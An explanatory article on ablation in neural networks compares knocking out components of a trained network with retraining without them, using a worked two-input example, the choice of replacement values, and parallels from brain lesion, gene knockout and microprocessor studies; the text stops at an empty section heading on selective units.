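# Knocking out components of a trained neural network versus retraining without them

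## What are the two experiments, and what does each one measure?

Ablation means removing part of a neural network to find out what that part contributes. Researchers either disable the part in a trained network and measure how much its performance drops, or train a new network without it and measure how much worse that network performs than one trained with the part. Papers report both measurements as ablation results.

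The two experiments can give very different results, and no fixed ratio converts one into the other. In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) ran both on networks that label every position along a stretch of genome. On simulated genomes, disabling a group of layers in the trained networks lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points, while training without those layers lowered it by 4. On real human genomes, the losses were 29 points and just under 2, a sixteenfold difference. In versions of the network that differed only in how they rescaled their internal signals, the difference shrank to between 1.1-fold and 1.3-fold.

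A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its smallest working piece is the unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. Units form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. A component is any part of a network that a researcher can remove. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) lists single units, attention heads and entire transformer layers as examples.

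### Three procedures under one name

In a knockout, the researcher takes a trained network, replaces one component's output with an uninformative value, often zero, and runs the network again with nothing else changed. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, did this to a network that steered a robot's metal loop along a bent wire. They split the units of one layer into ten groups, set the weights of one group at a time to zero, and compared the robot's movements before and after. The network isn't retrained after a knockout, but its later layers still compute their outputs from the altered signals. Sometimes those outputs shift in a way that partly compensates for the missing component. Researchers call this self-repair, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that it can make a knockout understate the component's importance.

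To retrain without the component, the researcher builds the same architecture minus that component, gives it new random weights, and trains it on the same data as the original network.

Write $f$ for the intact trained network, $f_{-c}$ for the same network with component $c$ knocked out, $g$ for a network trained without $c$, and $L$ for the loss. The knockout cost $K$ and the retraining cost $R$ are then

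$$K = L(f_{-c}) - L(f), \qquad R = L(g) - L(f).$$

Both measurements compare the intact network with one that lacks the component. The remaining weights in $f_{-c}$ were trained with the component present, while the weights in $g$ were trained without it.

Removal with fine-tuning is an intermediate between these two experiments. The researcher knocks out the component, then trains the remaining weights a little longer so they can adjust to its absence.

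Papers use the word "ablation" for knockouts, for retraining without a component, and for removal followed by fine-tuning. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the word into computing in the 1970s for removing parts of a system and observing its performance. The paper describes ablation in deep learning today as "widely used but broadly defined". *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interpretability (the study of how trained networks compute what they compute), treats ablations as the counterpart of brain lesions, which makes them knockouts. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), a gamma-ray astronomy paper, uses "ablation study" to mean retraining the model without a feature, and distinguishes this from analyzing a model that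 already exists. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues damaged trained networks and then gave them "recovery training", which is removal with fine-tuning. Shortly before, Lillian and colleagues had complained that most ablation studies of networks altered the design, which they considered closer to a search for good settings than to anything a biologist would call ablation.

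A few papers distinguish between these procedures. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026), for instance, separately tests switching a module off in a fixed network, physically deleting it, and retraining without it. If a paper reports only "an ablation", the reader has to check the methods section to see whether any training followed the removal.

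### Two inputs with the same content

A network with two weights is enough to make the experiments disagree. Its two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always equal the same number $x$, which has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1 across the data. The correct output is $x$. The network predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and the loss is the mean squared error. Because the inputs are equal, the loss is $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$, so any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect predictions. The inputs stand in for components here. Statisticians have removed inputs from models for decades to study variable importance, and much of the clearest mathematics on the subject comes from them.

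Three networks, all perfect, give these costs when zero takes the place of the missing input:

| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Knock out $x_1$ | Knock out $x_2$ | Knock out both | Retrain without $x_1$ | Retrain without $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −2) | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the correct answer is $x$. Without $x_1$, the network predicts $-2x$, which is off by $3x$, so the mean squared error is 9. Without $x_2$, it predicts $3x$, which is off by $2x$, so the mean squared error is 4. In general, knocking out an input from a perfect network produces a mean squared error equal to the square of that input's weight. Retraining without an input gives zero error in every row, because the one remaining weight goes to 1.

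The example contains both of the conditions that most often make the two experiments give different results. Redundancy means that two or more components carry the same information or can do the same job. Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are redundant in all three networks, because their redundancy depends on what the inputs contain and not on the weights. This is why retraining without one of them does not increase the error. Co-adaptation means that components have weights that work only in each other's presence. The weights 3 and −2 are an extreme case, since each alone gives a badly wrong prediction, and together they give the right one only because the negative weight cancels the surplus from the positive one. The weights 0.5 and 0.5 are a mild case. The network with weights 1 and 0 has no co-adaptation, because $x_1$ produces the right prediction alone.

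Knocking out both inputs raises the loss by 1 in every row of the table, because a network with no inputs predicts 0 whatever its weights were. When each input is knocked out separately, the two increases in loss add up to 0.5 for the weights (0.5, 0.5) and 13 for (3, −2). Single knockouts can therefore understate or overstate the importance of a pair of components, and you can't tell which from the single-knockout results alone.

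The random start determines which of the perfect networks training produces. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and with equal inputs it moves both weights by the same amount at every step. The difference $d = w_1 - w_2$ therefore never changes. Training ends at the weights $\left(\tfrac{1+d}{2}, \tfrac{1-d}{2}\right)$, and knocking out $x_1$ raises the loss by $(1+d)^2/4$. Starting differences of 1, 0 and 5 give the three rows of the table. In this example, then, the increase in loss after a knockout depends on the random start of the training run, while the increase after retraining depends only on the data and the architecture. The pattern is less exact in real networks, but Tian saw something similar, with the knockout increases varying 6.7 times as much across random starts as the retraining increases did.

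Fine-tuning after a knockout moves the loss from the knockout result toward the retraining result. If we knock out $x_1$ in the network with weights (3, −2) and keep training the remaining weight, that weight climbs from −2 toward 1. With a step size of 0.1, the loss falls by 36% at each step, from 9 to about 1 after five steps and 0.1 after ten. A loss reported after fine-tuning therefore means little unless the paper also states how long the fine-tuning lasted. In *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping*, Sun and Raskutti (2024) use fine-tuning to estimate how much the loss would rise if the model were fully retrained without each input. They start from the intact model's weights, replace the input with a constant, and run gradient descent for a small number of steps, which takes less computation than full retraining.

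Exact copies are rare in practice, and Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, worked out what happens when inputs merely overlap. (They call the knockout "dropout", a name better known for a method of training.) For a linear model that matches the process behind the data, with two inputs of variance 1, correlation $\rho$ and a weight $\beta_1$ on the input in question, their formulas reduce to

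$$K = \beta_1^2, \qquad R = \beta_1^2 (1 - \rho^2).$$

With no correlation, knocking out an input and retraining without it increase the loss equally. At a correlation of 0.9 the increase from the knockout is about five times the increase from retraining, and at 0.95 about ten times. With more inputs, the difference between the two increases is $\beta_1^2$ times the part of the input's variance that the other inputs can predict. A knockout measures everything the trained model takes from an input, including the part that other inputs could supply, which retraining leaves out.

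In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give another reason for the disagreement, which is that a knockout can test the model on cases that never occurred in training. The two-input network never saw a case where $x_1$ was 0 and $x_2$ was not. All perfect networks give the same output on the training data and differ only on these impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy status, where scrambling either one forces the model to make predictions about pregnant men. They also ran a simulation in which five inputs had equal influence on the answer and two of them were correlated at 0.9. When they scrambled the inputs to already trained neural networks and random forests, the correlated pair ranked above the other three. When they trained new models instead, the pair's importance fell because each input could stand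 in for the other.

The losses measured after knockout and after retraining are both valid. If the sensor for $x_1$ fails in a deployed network with weights (3, −2), the loss will be 9. Retraining could bring the loss back to 0, but it would produce a different network.

### What goes in the place of a removed component

Knocking out a component of a trained network means replacing its output with another value, and the choice of value affects how much performance drops. Zero ablation uses zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, drawn at random. Zero ablation is the easiest to apply but the hardest to justify. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a neutral value for a component inside a network; for example, a unit whose output stays around 50 would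 never normally send a 0 to the next layer.

In the two-input example, replacing an input with zero is the same as replacing it with its mean, because $x$ averages 0. Resampling doubles the increase in error from every knockout, so the last row of the table would read 18 and 8. Hooker and Mentch prove that in any linear model, replacing an input with shuffled values raises the error, on average, by twice the input's squared weight times its variance. Half of that increase comes from losing the right value and half from adding a wrong one. Now suppose $x$ averages 0.8 with a variance of 0.36, which keeps its mean square at 1. In the network with weights (1, 0), the effect of knocking out $x_1$ then depends only on the replacement value: the error rises by 1 with zero, 0.36 with the mean and 0.72 with a resampled value.

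Li and Janson call the two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component's output carried about the current input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes later layers treat the input as a different one or as something unlike anything in training. Only deletion is relevant to how much the component's information was worth. Their proposed method, optimal ablation, minimizes spoofing by replacing the output with whichever constant does the least damage. Retraining without the component doesn't require a replacement value.

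### Which cost should be larger

In every row of the table, retraining without the component raises the loss no more than knocking it out does. Three conditions together guarantee this. First, some setting of the reduced architecture's weights gives the same outputs as the knocked-out network. Second, training finds the best weights that the reduced architecture allows. Third, the researcher measures both increases in loss on the training distribution, the same kind of data on which training minimised the loss.

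The proof takes one line. Let $G$ be the set of all functions that the reduced architecture can compute. The retrained network $g$ has the lowest loss in $G$, and the knocked-out network $f_{-c}$ is a member of $G$, so

$$L(g) = \min_{h \in G} L(h) \le L(f_{-c}).$$

Subtracting $L(f)$ from both sides gives $R \le K$. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced residual networks, uses the same reasoning to argue that a deeper network should have a training error no greater than a shallower one's if its extra layers can pass their input through unchanged. There is no limit on how far $K$ can exceed $R$, because the increase in loss from knockout, $(1+d)^2/4$, can be arbitrarily large while the increase from retraining stays at 0.

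The requirement about expression usually holds for zero ablation. In a residual network each block adds its output to a running total, so a block whose output is zero is the same as no block. For mean ablation the next layer has to absorb a constant, which it can do if its units have biases, fixed numbers that they add to their sums. The inequality also holds for resampling if the reduced architecture can absorb a fixed value. Although the replacement is random, the resampled loss is an average over many fixed replacements, and at least one of those does no worse than the average. (Li and Janson use the same averaging step to prove that replacing a component with their best constant never raises the loss more than using zero, the mean or a resampled value.) The condition can fail when the replacement depends on the current input, for example when it is the component's output on the same sentence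 with the names changed. Such a value may still carry information about the sentence that the reduced network cannot compute.

Suppose a network retrained without a component has a higher loss on the training distribution than the original network with that component knocked out. If the reduced architecture can express the knocked-out network, then better weights exist and training did not reach them. Removing the component made optimization harder, so the component helped training find good weights, whatever it does once they are in place. Positional embeddings, which tell a transformer where each word is in the text, seem to help in this way. Transformers can do without them in principle, because each position attends only to earlier ones, which already lets the network work out the order. But *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) reports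 that transformers without them predict text worse throughout training, and attributes this to how slowly they develop attention that depends on position.

To test directly whether optimization limited the retrained network, we can copy the knocked-out network's weights into the reduced architecture and train from there. The loss starts at the knockout level and should fall. If it ends below the loss of the network trained from random weights, that network's training missed a better solution that the reduced architecture can represent.

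A violation that appears only on new data, with the training loss in the expected order, points to generalization instead. This can happen in the two-input network too. If its weights are (0.5, 0.5) and $x_2$ becomes pure noise of variance 1 in new data, the intact network has a loss of 0.5. Knocking out $x_1$ raises the loss to 1.25, a cost of 0.75. The network trained without $x_1$ puts its full weight on $x_2$ and has a loss of 2, so the retraining cost is 1.5. Training worked perfectly in both networks, but the retraining cost is higher because the retrained network depends entirely on the input that later failed.

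### Three claims about necessity

Calling a component "necessary" can mean at least three things, and *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) gives a measure for each. The paper covers inputs to statistical models, but the distinctions also apply to components.

A knockout tests the most modest claim, that this trained network uses the component. Fisher and colleagues define model reliance as the loss with an input scrambled divided by the loss without scrambling, so a value of 1 means no reliance and 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. If the trained network fails without the component, it needs the component to run, but this doesn't show whether a network trained differently would need it. Leavitt and Morcos make this criticism of single-unit knockouts in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020), because a knockout removes a unit from a network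 that was trained with the unit present.

Retraining without the component tests a different claim, that training benefits from it. If the resulting network is worse, the component is needed for training. Fisher and colleagues call the measure algorithm reliance, because the same procedure fitted both models. They add that comparing two models does not measure how much either one relies on the input. In the example, retraining without $x_1$ does not worsen performance, whether the original network is the one that ignores $x_2$ or the one that fails when either input is removed.

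The strongest claim is that no network of this kind can perform well without the component. To test such a claim, Fisher and colleagues take all the models in a class that have a loss within a set margin of a reference model's, and measure the range of their reliance on an input. If the lowest value is high, every good model depends on the input. Among the perfect two-input networks, the lowest reliance on $x_1$ is zero, at weights (0, 1), and there is no upper limit. So neither input is indispensable, but at least one is necessary, because with both removed the network makes the same prediction for every case, and no constant prediction has a loss below 1.

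The strongest claim is that no network in the class can perform well without the component. One network that performs well without it refutes the claim. A retrained network that performs badly does not prove the claim, because another training recipe might have succeeded, and a knockout provides almost no evidence about it. A proof has to cover the whole class of models. Fisher and colleagues did the necessary computation for linear and kernel regression but left it as an open problem for neural networks.

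Authors tend to claim more than even a well-run experiment supports. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a practical guide for engineers, notes that removing components one at a time measures each one's contribution on a given benchmark. It does not show that the components are independent, or that removing a second one would do harm. In the two-input example, retraining without one input doesn't reduce performance, whichever input is removed, but dropping both eliminates it.

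### What a fair retraining comparison needs

A researcher can knock out any number of components, one at a time, in a single trained network. Retraining requires a new network for each component, and several runs of each, because the random start affects the result. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) trained language models of 124 million parameters with and without some of their residual connections, using the same five seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training) for each design. The intact design ended with a validation loss between 4.560 and 4.592, while one of the reduced designs ended between 5.662 and 6.508. A single pair of runs could therefore have put the increase in loss at 1.1 or at 1.9. Either result would show that the reduced design was worse, but if the effect were a tenth as large, a single pair could not reliably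 show whether removing the connections raised or lowered the loss.

A harder problem is that researchers normally tune the hyperparameters (training settings such as the step size) on the intact design and then reuse them for the reduced one. *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (2025) trained language models in several languages with and without positional encodings, using the same hyperparameters, and no model without the encodings got its loss below 6. According to a footnote, the hyperparameters may suit the models that have the encodings. Unless researchers tune the hyperparameters for each design, part of the drop in performance after retraining may come from unsuitable hyperparameters rather than the missing component.

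Removing a component usually removes weights too, and the loss of size may matter more than the loss of the component. One remedy is to replace the component with something useless of the same size. Hooker and Mentch describe a version for inputs, which shuffles an input's values so that they carry no information, then trains the new model with the shuffled input included.

A near-zero performance loss after retraining without a component also needs careful interpretation. If there are only a few seeds and their results vary widely, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. *A Controlled Audit* sets a maximum tolerable loss in advance and counts the component as dispensable only if the results rule out a larger one.

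## What did lesion studies of brains show about inferring function from damage?

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had lost nearly all speech but still seemed to understand what people said. He found damage in the left frontal lobe and concluded that speech depends on that region. Researchers reason the same way when they knock out a component of a neural network. If an ability disappears, they conclude that the component serves that ability.

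That conclusion assumes that a damaged brain is the normal brain minus the damaged part, with everything else working as before. The neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza called this assumption transparency. If the other parts start to work differently in response to the damage, the patient's behavior reflects both the loss and those changes.

### Single and double dissociations

A lesion is damage to a limited area of the brain. If a lesion impairs one task and leaves another intact, neuropsychologists call the result a single dissociation. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from the patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. Afterward, H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of new events but could still repeat a short string of digits.

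A lesion that abolishes one task and spares another is weak evidence that the two tasks use different parts of the brain, because one task may be harder. Suppose both tasks use the same 100 units, but the first needs 80 of them and the second needs only 40. Destroying any 40 units leaves 60, which is too few for the first task but enough for the second.

No amount of damage to those 100 units could abolish the second task and spare the first, so a patient with the reverse pattern is much stronger evidence. Shallice and Warrington described one in 1970, known as K.F., who could reliably repeat only one or two digits but learned and retained new material normally. The two patients form a double dissociation, which rules out difficulty as the explanation and shows that the tasks depend on at least partly different things.

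Researchers have often gone further and concluded that the brain has a separate module for each task. Shallice warned against this inference in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988). Separate modules would produce double dissociations, but it doesn't follow that every double dissociation comes from separate modules.

### The howling radio and the network without modules

In *The Brain as an Engineering Problem* (1961), the psychologist Richard Gregory argued that the symptom caused by removing a part need not reveal the part's function. Removing a resistor from a radio can make the radio howl, but that doesn't mean the resistor's function is to suppress howling. The rest of the circuit produces the howl, for example because an amplifier feeds some of its output back into its input and nothing now keeps that feedback small. Physiologists had named "suppressor regions" of the brain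 on this kind of evidence. Similarly, if a language model starts repeating itself after a researcher knocks out an attention head, the head's function need not be to prevent repetition.

All this is compatible with the causal claim. The radio howls without the resistor, so the resistor matters to its normal working, and an engineer with the circuit diagram can explain how. Gregory thought that removing parts becomes informative once we have a model of the machine, because we can then use the model to predict what each removal should do. Damage is therefore more useful for testing a theory about a component than for coming up with one.

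Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged the stronger inference, that a double dissociation implies separate modules. He used a simulated network that he and Shallice had trained to read words aloud by way of their meanings. Half of the words were concrete and half were abstract, and the concrete words had many more features of meaning. A direct route led from the letters to a roughly correct meaning, which a "clean-up" loop then moved toward the exact one. Both kinds of word used both pathways. Even so, cutting connections in the direct route did more harm to abstract words, and severe damage to the clean-up loop did more harm to concrete ones. The many features of a concrete word helped the loop correct its meaning, so the network came to rely on the loop for those words. Abstract words got less help from the loop and needed an accurate direct route.

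Plaut's network showed a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, although it had no separate module for either. Plaut also made many lesions of the same size in the same place, each removing a different random set of connections, and their effects varied considerably. A theory based on one patient could therefore depend on which connections happened to be damaged.

The dissociation in Plaut's network showed that its two pathways contributed differently to the two kinds of word, but it didn't justify labeling each pathway by the words that suffered when it was damaged. Bullinaria and Chater (1995) damaged networks trained on regular and irregular mappings. In small networks, losing a few units could by chance wreck performance on either kind of mapping, while in larger networks without modules, damage tended to produce only single dissociations. A double dissociation is therefore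 better evidence of specialization in a large network than in a small one, though it still doesn't identify what the specialized parts do.

### Sudden loss and lasting loss

Whether researchers see a deficit can depend on how soon after the damage they look. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) compared temporary silencing with permanent lesions of the same brain areas in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. Their rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a drop of water. Earlier work in the same laboratory had shown that rats keep this skill after losing motor cortex, the area usually thought to control voluntary movement.

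When the team injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, it severely disrupted their timing and paw movements. The drug did more harm than the lesions had, even though it acted on only one hemisphere and on far less tissue. In one rat that received both treatments, the lowest dose of the drug disrupted its presses, but a lesion of its motor cortex had no effect on them when the team tested the rat ten days later. In five other rats, stimulating the motor cortex with light for as little as 50 milliseconds also interfered with the skill.

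Experiments on zebra finches produced the same contradiction. A small brain area called Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which generates the timing of the song. Five birds with Nif destroyed on both sides sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. Five others received muscimol in Nif, and their song degenerated into something like a young bird's babbling. The same dose injected slightly above Nif had no effect, so leakage into HVC does not explain the result.

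The lesioned birds had not sung on the first day, so a brief deficit could have gone unnoticed. To check, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. They analyzed the four of eleven birds that lost more than 80% of the area. HVC activity dropped at once. The birds started singing again a little over an hour later on average, and some of their songs were unrecognizable at first, but by the second day the song was back to normal. The more of Nif a lesion destroyed, the more HVC's activity during song initially changed, with a correlation of about 0.9.

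A simulation suggested why. It modeled HVC as a chain of neurons, each of which fires when the signal from the previous neuron plus the input from Nif crosses a threshold. With made-up numbers, the previous neuron might supply 8 and Nif 3, against a threshold of 10. Without Nif the total is 8, so the neuron stays silent and the song breaks off. If the neuron then lowers its threshold to 7, as real neurons do when their activity has been too low for a while, the chain, which still held the song after Nif was removed, works again.

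Otchy and colleagues call a brain region permissive if other regions depend on its activity but not on any information in it, and instructive if it supplies information or computation that the system can't get elsewhere. Abruptly silencing either kind of region can do great damage. In a neural network, comparing different replacements for a component's output helps to distinguish the two. If replacing the output with zero does heavy damage but replacing it with its average does almost none, the later layers depended on a steady signal from the component and very little on what it carried about the current input.

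### Two readings of recovery

When an animal recovers from a brain lesion, the damaged area may never have performed the impaired function. Its sudden loss may have temporarily disrupted other regions, an effect neurologists call diaschisis, and the deficit faded as those regions recovered. Alternatively, the area did perform the function, and the brain reorganized so that another region took over. In both cases, the lesion leaves no lasting deficit.

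Learning to do a task with a different region should take practice, which offers one way to separate the explanations. Otchy's rats had no practice between the lesion and the test, yet they returned to the same idiosyncratic movements as before, which favors disturbance. The finches are slightly weaker evidence because they sang while recovering, but their HVC activity pattern recovered mostly overnight.

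In 2018 a group at Columbia University studied barrel cortex, which receives signals from the whiskers, in mice that had to release a lever when a single whisker touched a pole in the dark. Switching off barrel cortex with light in ten mice lowered accuracy, though it stayed above chance. Surgically removing it in eleven mice had the same effect on the first day, but the animals recovered completely by the second session. Their accuracy jumped between the sessions, with no sign of gradual relearning within them. Trimming the whisker reduced accuracy to chance, so the mice had not switched to another sense.

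So far this looks like disturbance again, except that time alone was not enough for recovery. Eight more mice rested for three days after surgery, but they were just as impaired in their first session and recovered only afterwards, so they needed some renewed contact with the task. In another eight mice, the damage extended into the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, and these mice never recovered. The experiment doesn't settle whether the striatum had been doing the job from the start or was a backup that took over.

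Some recoveries do seem to depend on another area taking over. The review *Methods matter* describes two areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one, which should not happen if neither area mattered. Researchers who lesioned only one area would therefore have underestimated its role, the opposite of the error in the finches, where temporary silencing led researchers to overestimate Nif.

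### Removing an area before the animal learns

The animal experiment closest to retraining a network without a component is making a lesion before training. Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, made lesions both before and after training to test the timed lever presses. Kubie (2015) explains in *Brain Mechanisms of Skill Learning* that each rat timed its presses by inventing a sequence of movements that happened to last about 0.7 seconds and refining it over thousands of trials.

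Once the rats had mastered the skill, the team destroyed their motor cortex in one hemisphere and then in the other. Ölveczky, the study's senior author, said in the 2015 lecture *Neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution* that only one rat in eleven showed a significant effect. The others produced their own movement patterns on the first day of renewed training. Kubie notes that the exceptions were rats that had worked finger movements into their routine, and fine finger control requires motor cortex.

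The team lesioned the motor cortex of a separate group of eleven rats before training and compared them with fifteen intact rats. The intact rats learned the 700-millisecond interval over tens of thousands of trials, but the lesioned rats did not. One lesioned rat still hadn't settled on a suitable sequence after two months of training. Kawai and colleagues suggest that motor cortex "tutors" deeper structures, which then carry out the skill without it.

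Experiments on barrel cortex gave the opposite result. The Columbia group removed it from 14 untrained mice, and 9 of them learned the detection task, compared with 11 of 17 intact mice. The mice that learned took about the same number of sessions in both groups.

| Procedure in animals | Nearest procedure in networks | Rat motor cortex, timed presses | Mouse barrel cortex, detecting a pole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
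| Sudden silencing after training | Knockout | Severe disruption | Lower accuracy, still above chance |
| Permanent lesion after training, tested after recovery | Removal with fine-tuning, if the animal practices | No significant effect in 10 of 11 rats | Full recovery by the second session |
| Lesion before training | Retraining without the component | Rats could not learn the task | Learning as in intact mice |

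Sudden silencing alone would make both areas look necessary. Only the lesions made before training show that one of them matters for learning and the other does not. The table also qualifies Kawai's title. A rat can perform the skill without motor cortex if it has had some days to adjust, but it fails if the loss is abrupt.

Later work narrowed down which connections the tutoring depends on. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) silenced only the neurons that connect motor cortex to the striatum. This prevented rats from learning a skill but did not affect one they had already learned. Silencing the input from the thalamus, another deep structure, disrupted the learned skill and kept the rats from relearning it. These results are not quite a double dissociation between learning and performing. It is hard to see how anyone could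 obtain one, because an animal that can't perform a skill can't show that it has learned it.

Whether an animal needs a brain area for a behavior also depends on what else it has been trained to do. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution depends on demands for flexibility*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) trained rats to press three levers in order. Six rats practiced one fixed sequence until it was automatic, and all but one regained their earlier performance within days of losing their motor cortex. Seven others followed lights that signaled a changing sequence. The same lesion reduced their performance to roughly chance, about one success in twelve, and a month of further training did not fully restore it. When rats practiced a fixed sequence alongside the changing ones, even the fixed sequence came to depend on motor cortex.

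Researchers still disagree about skills that involve reaching and grasping. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* (2015) reports that inhibiting the cortex of mice stopped them from reaching for food, and concludes that the learned skill requires cortical activity. Given Otchy's experiments, sudden inhibition can't establish this without a lasting lesion for comparison, though the conclusion may well be right because grasping requires so much dexterity.

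### The same puzzle in genetics

Geneticists can suppress a gene in an embryo or breed an animal that lacks a working copy from conception. *Genetic Compensation Induced by Deleterious Mutations but Not Gene Knockdowns* (Rossi et al., 2015) compared the two methods on *egfl7*, a gene active in zebrafish blood vessels. Fish injected with a molecule that blocks the gene's product had severe vascular defects, but fish with a disabling mutation in the gene had no obvious defects.

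Most of the damage in the injected fish came from losing the gene's product rather than from toxicity of the injected molecule. The researchers showed this by injecting the same molecule into the mutants, which had no working gene to block and suffered much less than normal fish. They then found that the mutants, unlike the injected fish, had raised the activity of several related genes. Supplying the products of some of these genes to injected fish reduced their defects.

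*Genetic Compensation Triggered by Mutant mRNA Degradation* (El-Brolosy et al., 2019) traced the mutants' compensation to the faulty messenger RNA that a mutated gene produces, rather than to the missing protein. The cell destroys this RNA, which leads to higher activity in genes with a similar sequence. Mutants that produced no messenger RNA from the gene did not compensate in this way, and they had worse defects than mutants whose RNA decayed.

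The parallel with retraining a network is only partial. A network trained without a component compensates because training adjusts its weights to reduce errors. In the zebrafish, compensation depended on the kind of mutation, and two fish that lacked the protein from conception could differ in health.

### A processor with a known design

Nobody can check the inferences in any of these studies, because nobody knows the true function of the damaged part. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by studying a transistor-level simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in several early home computers. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors. Then they removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started.

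Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the few hundred others stopped only one game, but the chip has no parts for particular games. Its transistors implement simple operations such as adding and storing bits, and a game fails if it needs an operation that the missing transistor supported, so testing a fourth game would change which transistors appeared specific to one game. A neuroscientist with this result might still report a Donkey Kong transistor and a Space Invaders transistor, and the pair would form a perfect double dissociation.

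A defender of lesion studies can object that starting a video game is far too coarse a test. If Jonas and Kording had tested whether the damaged chips could add pairs of numbers, the adder's transistors would have stood out. I think the objection is correct, but it brings back Gregory's point, because one has to suspect that the chip contains an adder before choosing addition as the test.

### What carries over to neural networks

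Researchers can misinterpret a deficit in a network in all the ways they can misinterpret one in a brain. Knocking out one component can disturb others, a redundant component can look useless, and the ability that fails may be a poor description of what the component does. The practical difficulties are much smaller in a network, though. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that researchers can remove units precisely, measure every other unit's response, and know both the weights and every example the network has seen. Surgical lesions vary from animal to animal and can't be undone, whereas researchers can restore the same network after each knockout and remove a different unit, chosen arbitrarily or because it responds to faces.

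Researchers can also retrain a network without a component, using the same examples in the same order and the same starting values for the weights it shares with the full network. Kawai, by contrast, had to compare rats that lost their motor cortex before training with different rats that lost it afterwards.

Brain lesions and network knockouts differ in recovery. A finch's neurons adjusted their activity within hours of the loss, without anyone training them. A trained network's weights stay fixed, so a knockout has the same effect an hour or a year later. Any self-repair is complete by the time the network produces its output. Waiting for recovery therefore can't show whether a knockout removed information or only disrupted the parts downstream.

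Further training can help show whether a removed component was permissive, if the researcher restricts what the training may change. Fine-tuning only the units' biases would roughly imitate the change of threshold in the model of HVC. If performance returned after such a small adjustment, the component was probably permissive. If it returned only after the researcher let all the weights change, the component might still have been permissive, or the network might have learned a new way to do the task. The mice's recovery was ambiguous in the same way.

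## Are units that respond to a single class needed for classification?

Neuroscientists often study a neuron by finding out what it responds to, and researchers have studied artificial networks in the same way. In networks trained to classify images (as "cat" or "truck", for example), they found many units that respond mainly to one class. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested the natural assumption that such a network uses its cat units to recognize cats. They knocked out these selective units in trained networks, and later they trained new networks in a way that kept units from becoming selective.

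### How selective a unit is

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a measure from neuroscience. For each class, they averaged a unit's output over the test images of that class. Let $\mu_{max}$ be the highest of these averages and $\mu_{-max}$ the mean output over all the other classes. The class selectivity index is then

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}.$$

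If a unit's output averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else, its index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class has an index of 0, and a unit that responds to only one class has an index of 1.

A unit can have a low index and still provide a lot of information about the class, because the index only measures preference for one class. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. A unit that outputs 1 for cats and 0 for everything else has an index of 1. A unit that outputs 1 for five of the classes and 0 for the other five has an index of only 0.38, but it provides more information on average about an image's class, one bit compared with 0.47. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's output reduces uncertainty about the class, and got similar results.

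The "single directions" in their title can be individual units or weighted sums of several units, such as 0.6 times one unit's output plus 0.8 times another's. If a layer has 100 units, its response to an image is a point in a space with 100 axes, one for each unit, and each unit or weighted sum corresponds to a direction in that space. A network could therefore represent "cat" along a direction that combines many units, none of which is selective for cats.

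### Knockouts of selective units

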